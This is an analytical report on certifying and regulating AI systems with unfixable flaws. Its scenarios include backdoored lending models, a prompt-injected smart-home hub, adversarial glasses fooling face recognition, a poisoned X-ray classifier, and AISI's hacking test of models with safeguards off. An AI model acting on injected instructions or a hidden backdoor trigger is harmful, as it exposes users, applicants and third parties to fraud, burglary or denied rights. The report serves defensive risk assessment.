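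**Limits on the system.** *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors that make an AI agent secretly call a tool while the user sees the usual reply, so checking the replies would not reveal the call. Fixed software that decides which tools the model may call, and with what data, still works because it does not depend on recognising the backdoor's trigger.

### Assessing the loan tool as if it had a backdoor

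The checks before the sale can make a backdoor less likely, but the firm cannot reliably estimate the probability that one remains. It can instead assume the model has a backdoor that works every time, and calculate the damage.

Suppose the tool may approve loans of up to €2,000 on its own, but no more than 50 a month to new customers. A loan officer decides on larger loans. Even if fraudsters got all 50 loans and repaid nothing, the lender would lose at most €100,000 a month, and it can decide whether the time saved is worth that risk.

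A hidden blacklist is more serious under the AI Act, because it harms applicants' rights and a cap on approvals does not protect them. The firm therefore stops the tool from refusing applications. If the tool would refuse 6,000 applications a year and an officer needs 15 minutes for each, this takes the lender 1,500 hours a year, or roughly one full-time post. Like the recruiters who check CVs, the officers must not see the tool's recommendation.

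The firm can test this arrangement by planting its own backdoor in a copy of the model. Suppose it submits 200 sound applications that contain the trigger, and the copy recommends refusing 196. The officers approve 190 of those 196 and refuse 6, or about 3 per cent. If they also refuse about 3 per cent of similar applications without the trigger, the backdoor has made no measurable difference to the outcome.

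On these terms the firm can reasonably accept the tool, although it still does not know whether the supplier's model is clean. If a lender insists on automatic refusals, the firm should at least require a second, independent model to agree with each refusal, and measure how many sound applications both models refuse. If the firm can rent only one model and nobody reviews the refusals, it has no evidence that the harm from a blacklist would be limited, and should not sell the tool for that use.

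The firm also needs a plan in case someone discovers a backdoor later. It can check whether its version is affected by comparing the hash of its model file with the published one. Repairing the model is a poor option. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) works only once the defender has identified the trigger. Stopping automatic approvals that day and moving to another supplier's model is safer, though the firm then has to assess the new model from the beginning.

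## Common Criteria: grading attacks by the effort they take

The firm with the loan tool had to work out its own way to accept a model that might contain a backdoor. Laboratories that test smart cards, firewalls and other IT products have shared a method for accepting known weaknesses for decades. The method is part of Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation also published as ISO/IEC 15408. It requires a laboratory to show that an attacker of a stated strength cannot exploit the flaws the laboratory found, but not that the product is free of flaws.

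More than thirty countries recognise Common Criteria certificates, and some government buyers require them, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of why evaluations fail. Patel, who has evaluated products at an accredited American laboratory, writes that an evaluation often takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### From security target to residual vulnerability

The maker begins with a security target, a document that sets out which part of the product the laboratory will evaluate and which security requirements that part must meet. For common types of product, the maker can base the target on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for that type. The laboratory judges the product only against the security target, and a national certification scheme reviews the laboratory's work.

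Common Criteria's official evaluation methodology, *CEM:2022* (2022), has five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5). At level 1, the assessor searches public sources for known weaknesses. At level 5, the assessor also methodically examines the maker's design documents and source code. For each suspected weakness, the assessor devises an attack, tries it, and documents it so that a colleague could repeat it.

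If an attack works, the assessor scores the effort it took. The product fails if an attacker of the strength assumed at that level could make the same effort. If only a stronger attacker could, the assessor records a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still pass.

| Points | Attacker needed | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
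| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

The points measure an attacker's effort and leave out the harm an attack would do, so a residual vulnerability is not the same as a residual risk. The product's maker or whoever writes a protection profile accounts for harm earlier, by choosing a higher level for a product that guards something valuable.

The laboratory lists each residual vulnerability and its points in a technical report that goes to the scheme but not to buyers. The list can be incomplete. A note from FMV, the Swedish defence agency responsible for the country's scheme, requires assessors to report only vulnerabilities in the next category up. A Swedish evaluation at level 2 can therefore leave out a known attack that needs a Moderate attacker.

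### The five factors

The assessor adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises month by month to half a year; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts in different fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
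| Access to the product | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke equipment 9 |

The time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it. If the attacker cannot get enough access, the assessor treats the weakness as not exploitable and gives it no score.

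Common Criteria describes these values as "not mathematically proven" and allows schemes to adjust them to the technology. Smart cards have their own guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). Nobody appears to have published a similar guide for machine learning, so evaluators have to use the general table.

### Scoring two attacks on an entry system

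Suppose an office building buys an entry system with two models. A language model reads e-mailed requests for visitor passes and sends a door code to visitors who meet the building's rules. A face recognition model opens an inner door for staff.

A hobbyist who has read about prompt injection spends an afternoon writing an e-mail that gets a stranger a code. An expert spends three weeks making a pair of patterned glasses that cause the camera to mistake the wearer for an employee. The expert writes software to design the pattern using a publicly available face recognition model, then needs a few hours at the door to test it. The scores below are illustrations, not a laboratory's findings.

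| Factor | E-mail | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An afternoon: 0 | Three weeks: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **3 (Basic)** | **15 (Moderate)** |
| Levels the product fails | 1 to 5 | 4 and 5 |

The result for the e-mail attack hardly depends on the details. Even if the attack took an expert a whole week and required some time with the product, it would score only 8, and the system would still fail every level. Many products built on language models would probably fail too, and the scale has no lower level to separate the better ones from the worse.

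The score for the glasses is more sensitive to how the laboratory classifies the equipment. The methodology counts "simple attack scripts" as standard equipment and "more extensive" ones as specialised, and two competent laboratories could easily disagree about which description fits the expert's software. If the laboratory considered it simple, the total would drop to 11 and the system would fail level 3 as well.

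An attack also scores more points if it requires secret knowledge. If glasses designed on a public model did not work, and the attacker needed the maker's confidential weights, the knowledge would count as sensitive. The total would rise to 22, and the system would fail only level 5. But the maker should not get those points just for keeping the weights secret, because the assessor has to consider the easiest attack that works.

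### A low success rate earns no points

The five factors do not include the attack success rate. Suppose the maker trains the language model until the hobbyist's e-mail works only once in 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who sends 300 e-mails still has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one code. At one e-mail a minute this takes five hours, which scores 0 because it is less than a day. The total is therefore still 3, even though the model is far more resistant than before.

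The omission matters less for smart cards than for e-mail attacks. An attacker can resend an e-mail for free, but an attempt on a smart card can destroy the card. An attack that ruins 99 cards for every success therefore requires a large supply of cards, which the assessor counts under access.

The method does give credit for limiting access. If the building accepts requests only from staff accounts, an outsider cannot send the e-mail. A compensating measure in the product's surroundings can turn a fail into a pass if the assessor judges that it makes the weakness infeasible to exploit. Common Criteria gives the example of regular patrols that would catch an intruder who needed two weeks beside the equipment. It does not allow this argument for a product that attackers can reach over a network or one whose physical surroundings are unknown.

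Such a certificate depends on the buyer keeping the patrols going or the mailbox closed. Patel warns that a maker can assign one security function after another to the surroundings, each for a good reason, until the laboratory has little left to evaluate.

### When someone publishes the attack

Suppose the expert puts the software for the glasses online, and a shop starts selling finished frames to anyone who uploads two photographs. The attacker now needs no expertise, no special equipment and less than a day. Only the point for access remains, so the score drops from 15 to 1. The entry system has not changed, but it would now fail every level. AI systems that carry out attacks could lower the score in the same way, by supplying the expertise and reducing the time needed.

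Common Criteria recognises that people create and freely distribute attack tools that take little skill to use. An assessor can take a known tool into account, but the points on an existing certificate do not fall when a new one appears.

Smart-card laboratories handle part of this problem by scoring an attack twice, once for working it out and once for using it on another card. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, compare the two methods. In the smart-card version, time counts for up to 6 points in the first phase and up to 10 in the second. An attack that takes months on every card therefore keeps much of its score after publication. Scoring machine learning attacks twice would be an easy improvement, because it would show that nearly all the effort behind the glasses goes into the first pair. The slides also describe the scaling of attacks as "catastrophic"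 and note that evaluations hardly consider attacks made of several parts. An intruder at the office building might combine two attacks, using the e-mail to get through the outer door and the glasses to get through the inner one.

The points also cover only attacks that the laboratory thought of. In 2017, researchers published ROCA, a weakness in how certain chips generated encryption keys. Laboratories had certified some of these chips as resistant to attackers of High strength. Patel also recounts how researchers used a small hole in the case and a paperclip to defeat a certified device for entering card PINs. Both products had precise specifications. An assessor of a trained model has no such specification to search, and so has even less reason to believe that the list of attacks is complete.

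### Retraining and the certified version

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Retraining a model creates a new version that the certificate does not cover, though the certificate remains valid for the old one. If the maker of the entry system retrains its models every month and the evaluation takes half a year, the certificate will describe models that most customers have already replaced.

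Makers can apply to extend a certificate to a minor update. Patel points out that schemes process these applications much more slowly than attackers exploit new flaws, so customers must either install the update and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with a known weakness. This problem is particularly bad for machine learning, where retraining is a common response to a new attack but is hard to present as a minor update because it changes so many weights.

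Patel describes two possible changes, neither of which a scheme can use yet. The first is to certify the process that produces new versions and evaluate a sample of them. The second is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest of the product change. The second would suit part of the entry system. If ordinary software holds back every visitor's code until an employee confirms the visit, that software can stay the same however often the maker retrains the language model. A certificate for it would still be useful after a year, though it would not cover the camera.

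### Writing a requirement for a trained model

A security target for a firewall can list the encryption methods it accepts, and the laboratory can try each one. Patel considers it unclear what to require of a classifier, or what a prescribed test of that requirement would look like, because people discover a model's typical failures instead of specifying them beforehand.

Makers may write requirements that are not in the standard's catalogue, but each must be measurable and objective enough to show whether the product conforms. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) repeats this condition in slightly different words. "The language model ignores malicious instructions" would not satisfy it, since nobody can list all malicious instructions or always tell them from harmless ones. "The system sends no code until the employee named in the request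 has confirmed the visit" would satisfy it, because the assessor can test this even if the model obeys every instruction it receives.

The inner door is an intermediate case. "The door opens only for staff" is a clear requirement, because it is a matter of fact whether the person at the door is the employee the system recognised. No face recognition model always meets this requirement, but Common Criteria does not demand that, because the chosen level determines which attackers the product must resist. It is much harder to write a clear requirement for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because doctors may disagree about the right answer to a question. The maker of a machine learning product can therefore write a protection target when it can state what must never happen, even if nobody can specify how the model should respond to every input.

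### Certificates for AI products so far

The clearest attempt to apply the Common Criteria to machine learning is the certification of MindSpore, Huawei's set of tools for building machine learning models. TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified MindSpore in 2022, and the MindSpore project called the certificate the first in the world for an AI framework. Version 1.9 was certified in April 2024 at EAL4, a standard package of requirements that includes vulnerability analysis at level 3.

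According to *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (Brown, 2024), MindSpore's certified functions include generating adversarial examples and hardening image models against them. In six weeks of penetration tests, the laboratory attacked hardened models with adversarial examples from other frameworks and found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

However, the certificate does not cover applications that people build with MindSpore to train or run a model. A company that uses MindSpore to harden its own camera software cannot claim that the laboratory tested the result. The public report also gives no attack success rate, so a reader cannot tell how much the hardening helps. sec-certs, a database of certificates, lists this one as valid until April 2029, five years after the tests, but Brown advises customers to set their own reassessment date because attack methods develop.

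Another certificate did not cover the product's AI functions. In March 2025, the Swedish company Clavister announced that its "AI-powered" firewall software had received an EAL4 certificate with additions. Three months later, Clavister (2025) clarified that the AI functions were not part of the security target. A buyer who read only the first announcement could easily have believed that a laboratory had tested the AI functions by attacking them.

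The American scheme tries to prevent such gaps. As atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 core functionality* explains, makers must include all of a product's core functions in the evaluation. But the rule works through protection profiles, so it may have little effect on an AI function that no profile describes. The scheme also refuses to list products with certain known vulnerabilities. According to atsec's *Crucial updates to vulnerability mitigation*, these are vulnerabilities that can be exploited remotely and lead to consequences such as leaked passwords or a bypassed login. The e-mail attack might qualify, but the attack with glasses would not, because someone has to wear them at the door.

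*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), a talk at the annual Common Criteria conference in October 2026, proposed a profile for machine learning systems in general. It uses prEN 18282, the draft European standard, to define what to protect, and uses ordinary penetration testing instead of concentrating on attacks against the model. This testing should work well for the door codes, but it would miss the glasses unless the testers also attacked the face recognition model.

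Outside Common Criteria, Germany's national cybersecurity agency has published criteria, AIC4, for auditing AI cloud services. When the MindSpore team prepared Huawei's text recognition service for such an audit, one model was only 66 per cent accurate under attack. The team then added a detector and reports that it identifies adversarial examples with over 95 per cent accuracy, but does not mention adaptive attacks.

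Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 established the EUCC, the EU's own scheme based on Common Criteria. Its "substantial" assurance level requires vulnerability analysis at level 1 or 2, and its "high" level requires 3 or more. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement, but only for what the certificate covers and only if the Official Journal lists the scheme. A certificate like Clavister's, which left out the AI functions, would therefore be of little help to a provider. No EUCC certificate for a trained model appears to exist.

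### Borrowing the points without the certificate

The best reason to adopt the method is that it sets out how an unfixed flaw counts in the assessment. The AI Act requires resilience against unauthorised third parties but does not specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. Under Common Criteria, the maker of the entry system would have to choose that strength, and the laboratory would have to record that the glasses work and how much effort they took to develop. The maker could not pass by stating that no better defence is known, because the score depends on whether the attack succeeds, not on how hard the maker tried to prevent it.

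There are good reasons not to adopt the whole system. An evaluation costs too much and takes too long for a model that changes every month. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and Patel notes that this puts commercial pressure on the part of the work that depends most on the assessor's persistence. The introduction to ISO/IEC 15408-1 warns that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can lead to meaningless results. A score can also fall from 15 to 1 when someone opens a web shop, which makes it a poor basis for a certificate that lasts five years.

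A provider can avoid most of these problems by using the points in its own risk assessment. For each attack that works, it can record the five values, the attack success rate, which the table lacks, and the event that would make the score obsolete. For the glasses, the score becomes obsolete when someone publishes a design tool or sells finished frames. Until then, the building's managers might accept the 15-point score for an office with little worth stealing. Once frames are on sale, the provider should tell them to post a guard at the inner door or switch to badges, without waiting for the next evaluation.

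## Flaws known before a fix exists: the Cyber Resilience Act and medical devices

Once patterned glasses go on sale, the managers of an office building can post a guard at the door, but the maker of the entry system must decide whether to keep selling the units in its warehouse. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act governs this decision for most connected hardware and software. It does not cover medical devices, according to Mondaq's *CRA Countdown* (2026). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a procedure for flaws in medical devices since 2016.

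### When a vulnerability is "exploitable"

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), requires manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The requirement holds "where applicable" and on the basis of a cybersecurity risk assessment. Under the Act, a vulnerability is a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is exploitable if it has "the potential to be effectively used by an adversary under practical operational conditions".

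Suppose a company plans to sell a smart-home hub with a built-in language model. The hub reads text messages aloud and controls the lights, heating and front-door lock. A burglar sends the owner a fake delivery notice containing an instruction to unlock the door. In tests, 36 of 200 such messages unlock it. The company cannot remove the weakness, because prompt injection has no complete fix.

Read strictly, the Act bans the hub, because prompt injection is a weakness known across the industry and anyone can attempt it by sending a text message. The Act defines "exploitable" by what an adversary can do, so the lack of a fix does not help the company. By the same argument, the Act would ban any product in which a language model reads messages, web pages or documents from strangers.

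Under the other reading, the whole product is judged under the conditions in which people use it. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) support this reading. They state that the Act does not require a product to be free of all vulnerabilities, and that manufacturers must judge case by case whether a vulnerability is exploitable. Relevant factors include how much the product uses the vulnerable code, what access an attacker needs, and whether compensating controls are in place. For example, a manufacturer may conclude that a smartphone flaw is not exploitable if an attacker has to tamper with the inside of the phone, perhaps with a laser.

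The first two factors count against the hub, because the model processes every message and the burglar needs only a phone number, so the company has to rely on the third. It changes the lock so that ordinary software opens it only after the owner enters a PIN on a phone. In a new test, 36 of 200 messages still make the model send the unlock command, but none opens the door without the PIN. A burglar could also turn off the heating, which might burst the pipes of an empty house in January, so the company has the software refuse any setting below 8 degrees.

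The second reading is more convincing, because the Act ties the ban to a risk assessment and the definition refers to practical conditions. The Act also sets out how high-risk AI systems can comply with it, which would make little sense if it banned nearly all of them. Even under this reading, the ban still applies to the first version of the hub, because its door opens without a PIN.

A company might also claim that it knows of no message that works on its hub, because it has never tried any. This defence is weak when the type of attack is public. An assessor can send 200 messages in an afternoon and tell the company which ones worked.

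### No guidance yet on language models

The Commission's FAQs do not state its official position. In July 2026 it published longer guidance, with 67 practical examples, on scope, product changes, support periods, risk assessment and reporting. This guidance is not binding either, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains.

More specific guidance may follow. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), officials were preparing guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact, including their security requirements. They tentatively aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026 but do not appear to have published it yet. The minutes also list practical advice from ENISA on package managers and software updates, but this advice does not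 settle how to treat prompt injection.

For the hub, this decision probably falls to a notified body. The Act classes smart-home assistants as important products, and their makers may assess these themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. In July 2026, the Official Journal had not cited any harmonised standard for the Act. The first European standard to support it came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, but publication alone does not give a presumption of conformity.

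### How compliance counts towards the AI Act

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act deals with products that are also high-risk AI systems. Such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act on three conditions:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Act's requirements.
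- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

Because of the third condition, this route saves less work than it seems to. A provider still has to show that its system is resilient enough against the attacks that Article 15 covers, although it can do so in one set of documents instead of two. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the provider must demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately.

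Some AI systems cannot use this route. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Guidance Now Out* (2026) reports that, under the July guidance, software that runs remotely is not a covered product just because users can access it. A CV-screening program that a hospital installs on its own computers would be covered. If the hospital used the same program through a website, it probably would not be covered, and the provider would have to meet Article 15 directly.

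The AI Act normally determines who assesses a system that falls under both laws. But if the AI Act would let the provider of an important product assess it alone, the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedures apply to the security requirements, so the provider cannot use the AI Act to avoid a notified body.

### After the sale

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies when the manufacturer places a product on the market. After that, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

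Six months after the hub's launch, a researcher finds a message that changes the text on the owner's phone to "Enter PIN to confirm delivery", and some owners unlock the door without realising it. The company must now "address and remediate" the flaw without delay, in proportion to the risk. Under the Commission's FAQs, it can sometimes do this without a patch, through a workaround, new instructions or advice on how to disable a feature. The company could stop the language model from sending any command to the lock, and owners would use a key until the company had a better solution.

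If another company supplied the model, the hub's maker must tell that supplier about the flaw but remains responsible for its own product. If the supplier does not help, the FAQs suggest disabling the affected functions, replacing the component or writing a patch. A manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall a product if it cannot adequately deal with a very serious flaw, though the Commission expects this to be exceptional.

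Hubs already in shops can stay there, because the company placed them on the market before anyone knew of the flaw. They may need an update as soon as buyers switch them on. EU product law generally treats each physical unit separately, so identical hubs that have not yet left the factory must meet the condition for sale with the new attack taken into account.

Replacing the model may also be a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the security requirements, and the manufacturer must then assess the product again as if it were new. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomes clarifications that make routine security fixes less likely to cause a disproportionate burden. But a new language model could change the hub's behaviour far more than a routine fix.

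### What the manufacturer must report

The reporting duty is the only one of these that manufacturers already have to meet. It took effect on 11 September 2026 and also covers products sold before that date. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for uses such as recruitment and credit checks start to apply.

Manufacturers must report a vulnerability if it is "actively exploited", meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. *Vulnerability Coordination*, by Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), analyses how this term relates to known vulnerabilities and to the "known exploited" vulnerabilities that US authorities list. The hub's flaw is known once the researcher demonstrates it, but the manufacturer does not have to report it until there is reliable evidence that a burglar has used it.

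According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the company must send ENISA and a national response team an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the company is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that someone is exploiting the flaw. The company must also inform affected users. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

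The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Disconnecting the model from the lock counts as a mitigating measure, so the 14 days start when the company does that. If the deadline depended on a complete fix for prompt injection, the company might never have to send the report.

### When AI agents look for the flaws

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that AI agents which find and exploit flaws in large numbers undermine this system. The paper concerns attacks by AI on ordinary products and leaves aside weaknesses of AI products, such as prompt injection. It identifies four assumptions behind the Act:

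- Finding flaws takes skilled people, who are scarce.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale.
- Exploitation is rare enough to notice.
- Repairs keep pace with discoveries.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work if the first fails, because manufacturers can prioritize the most dangerous flaws and document their reasons. It is more serious if the other three fail, since a product can pass every check and become easy to attack a week later without having changed.

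The paper's main evidence is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known exploit. Across 3,549 cases, the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. These figures include only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority. Most of the fall happened before 2024, and Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that AI agents did not cause it.

The proposed solution is continuous conformity. A certificate would state that an AI agent keeps attacking the product with current methods and reports the flaws it finds for repair, rather than describe the product on a single day. Regulators would also define a baseline for attackers' abilities and reopen assessments when those abilities grew. This would correct a weakness of Common Criteria certificates, whose scores don't change when someone publishes an attack tool.

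Mayoral-Vilches tested a defensive agent on two robots. The share of goals that an attacking agent reached fell from 79 to 14 per cent on a humanoid robot and from 75 to 8 per cent on a lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the tested product, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Mayoral-Vilches also warns that a defensive agent gives attackers another target, needs human supervision and costs money that small manufacturers may not have.

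The Act already requires manufacturers to test regularly, update their risk assessments and deal with new flaws for years after the sale, so the claim that it fails is also too strong. But it lacks a rule that reopens the conformity assessment when attackers improve and the product stays the same. The Commission sees the growing abilities of AI models as a reason to implement the Act quickly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*.

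Continuous testing would only partly help the hub's maker. An agent that sent the hub 200 new messages every night would soon detect a rise in the success rate from 18 to 60 per cent. It might also have found the misleading PIN request before the researcher did. But it could not repair the model, so the company would still have to decide what the model may control.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

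The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) assumes that nobody can secure a device completely. For each flaw, the manufacturer assesses how easily an attacker could exploit it and how badly that could hurt a patient. The guidance gives five levels of severity, from negligible (such as temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death).

The manufacturer then has to classify the risk as controlled or uncontrolled, even in an unclear case. The risk is controlled if the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptable. A leak of medical records does not count as patient harm here, though other laws may require the manufacturer to prevent it.

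The FDA acknowledges that the probability of an attack is often very hard to estimate. A manufacturer may use a reasonable worst case or assume that the attack will happen, but the FDA suggests using a vulnerability scoring system instead. Scores in the system it gives as an example depend on factors such as the access an attacker needs, whether working attack code exists and whether a fix is available. For a model flaw that nobody can repair, assuming an attack is the safer choice, because attack code may become public at any time.

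Compensating controls can change a flaw from uncontrolled to controlled. The FDA defines them as safeguards outside the device's design that users put in place, such as disconnecting a device from the hospital network if it works safely without a connection. The FDA prefers protection built into the device, but accepts a compensating control as a long-term solution if it makes the risk acceptable.

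The guidance gives two periods for uncontrolled risks, both counted from the day the manufacturer learns of the flaw:

| Time | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | Tells customers about the flaw and its effects, identifies interim compensating controls, and makes a plan to reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Within 60 days | Fixes the flaw, checks that the fix works, and distributes it |

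Manufacturers must normally report uncontrolled vulnerabilities to the FDA, but the agency does not intend to enforce this if they keep to both periods, know of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw, and actively share information through a recognised industry group. A manufacturer that needs 90 days to fix a flaw therefore has to report it, but does not automatically break the law by taking that long.

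If no repair exists, the manufacturer must still reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A customer notice is incomplete if it describes the danger but not how to reduce it to that level. The law firm satisfied ETSI's rule on passing on threats by e-mailing its lawyers a warning about leaks, but a similar e-mail would not be enough here. If the risk stays uncontrolled, the FDA may treat the device as likely to cause serious harm or death and take action against the manufacturer.

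### What the FDA asks about AI

The 2016 guidance does not discuss attacks on machine learning. The FDA's main guidance on security before a device goes on sale dates from February 2026. This newer guidance treats cybersecurity as part of the manufacturer's quality management, from design and purchasing to the period after sale, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). It recommends security controls but requires no specific technical measures, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* notes.

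The FDA was more specific in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It lists data poisoning, model evasion, model theft and data leakage among the threats to consider, and asks manufacturers to explain how their security tests address the risks to the model. Like the European texts, the draft sets no acceptable attack success rate.

### An X-ray classifier from day 1 to day 60

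A company sells an X-ray machine with an image classifier that moves images of suspected collapsed lungs to the top of the radiologists' list. Radiologists read every image, but one that the classifier marks as normal may wait eight hours. On 1 March, a researcher shows the company that faint changes to an image file can make a collapsed lung look normal to the classifier. The company tries the attack on 200 images, and it works on 120.

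1. **Severity.** A patient with an untreated collapsed lung can die, so the company chooses the highest level.
2. **Exploitability.** An attacker has to alter the file on its way through the hospital network. Malware on one hospital computer might be enough, and the researcher plans to publish the code.
3. **Existing safeguards.** A radiologist would notice the collapsed lung, but perhaps eight hours too late. The risk is uncontrolled.
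4. **By 31 March.** The company tells all hospitals about the flaw. It asks them to put the machine on a separate network and have a radiologist read images marked as normal within an hour. A hospital with 72 such images a day has to read three an hour.
5. **By 30 April.** The company first retrains the classifier, but new attacks still fool it with 110 of 200 images. It then changes the machine so that it signs every image, and the software sends any image without a valid signature straight to a radiologist. Testers alter 200 signed images on the network, and the software catches all of them.

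The classifier is hardly better than before, but the company can now call the risk controlled, provided attackers cannot get into the machine that signs the images. If the company knows of no injured patient and belongs to an industry group, it can rely on the FDA's promise not to enforce the reporting rule. The signature check is outside the model but part of the device, so the FDA would class it as a design control, not a compensating control.

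Poisoned training data would be harder to deal with. Suppose the classifier has learned to mark any image as normal if it shows a small metal tag in one corner. The machine would correctly sign such an image, because the tag really was there. The company could return to an earlier model if it had one trained on clean data. Otherwise the hospitals would have to keep reading every image marked normal within an hour, so the classifier would save them little time. A hospital without enough radiologists should switch off the ranking and read images in the order they arrive.

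### A condition for sale and a procedure for the meantime

The Cyber Resilience Act sets conditions that the hub's maker must meet before selling it. After the sale, the Act sets deadlines in hours for reporting an attack, but requires only that the maker repair the flaw "without delay". The FDA's guidance covers what a medical device manufacturer should do until a flaw is repaired, including what to tell users, when to have an interim safeguard in place and when a warning is not enough.

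The FDA's approach also has gaps. It is a recommendation, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and a hub that leaked its owner's messages would count as harmless under it. Its second period is also workable only if manufacturers can usually find a fix within 60 days, which is unrealistic when the fix has to be made inside a model.

European authorities could still use the 30-day and 60-day periods to judge whether a manufacturer has acted without delay. The day after the researcher's report, the hub's maker can cut the connection between the model and the lock. Within 30 days, it can tell owners why, and within 60 it can test a PIN request whose text the model cannot change. If the request fails the test, the model should stay disconnected from the lock until researchers find a better defence.

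## General-purpose models tested with their safeguards off

Developers of general-purpose AI models can assess misuse the way a medical device maker can assess an attack, by assuming that it will happen. They or outside testers switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse dangerous requests, then measure how much harm someone could do with the model.

In the earlier cases, an attacker made a model fail and harmed people who relied on it or were judged by it. Here the model does what its user wants, and the harm falls on a third party, such as a company whose network the user breaks into. The method is still relevant to flaws without a fix because the safeguards have such a flaw. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, but attackers can get past both with a jailbreak.

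In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that every system it had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works for many different forbidden requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That will deter a casual user but not a criminal gang, so an assessor needs to know what the model can do once the safeguards have failed.

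### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, Zero Energy. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's NCSC helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike earlier simulations, this one had no weak path planted for models to find.

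Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test network, which had separate Windows systems for office work, management and research. Its protections included single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs. Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research system's main administrator account, which would give it control of that system. The testers gave it this goal and no further help.

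AISI tested three models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with their cyber safeguards disabled.

| Model | Runs in which it reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

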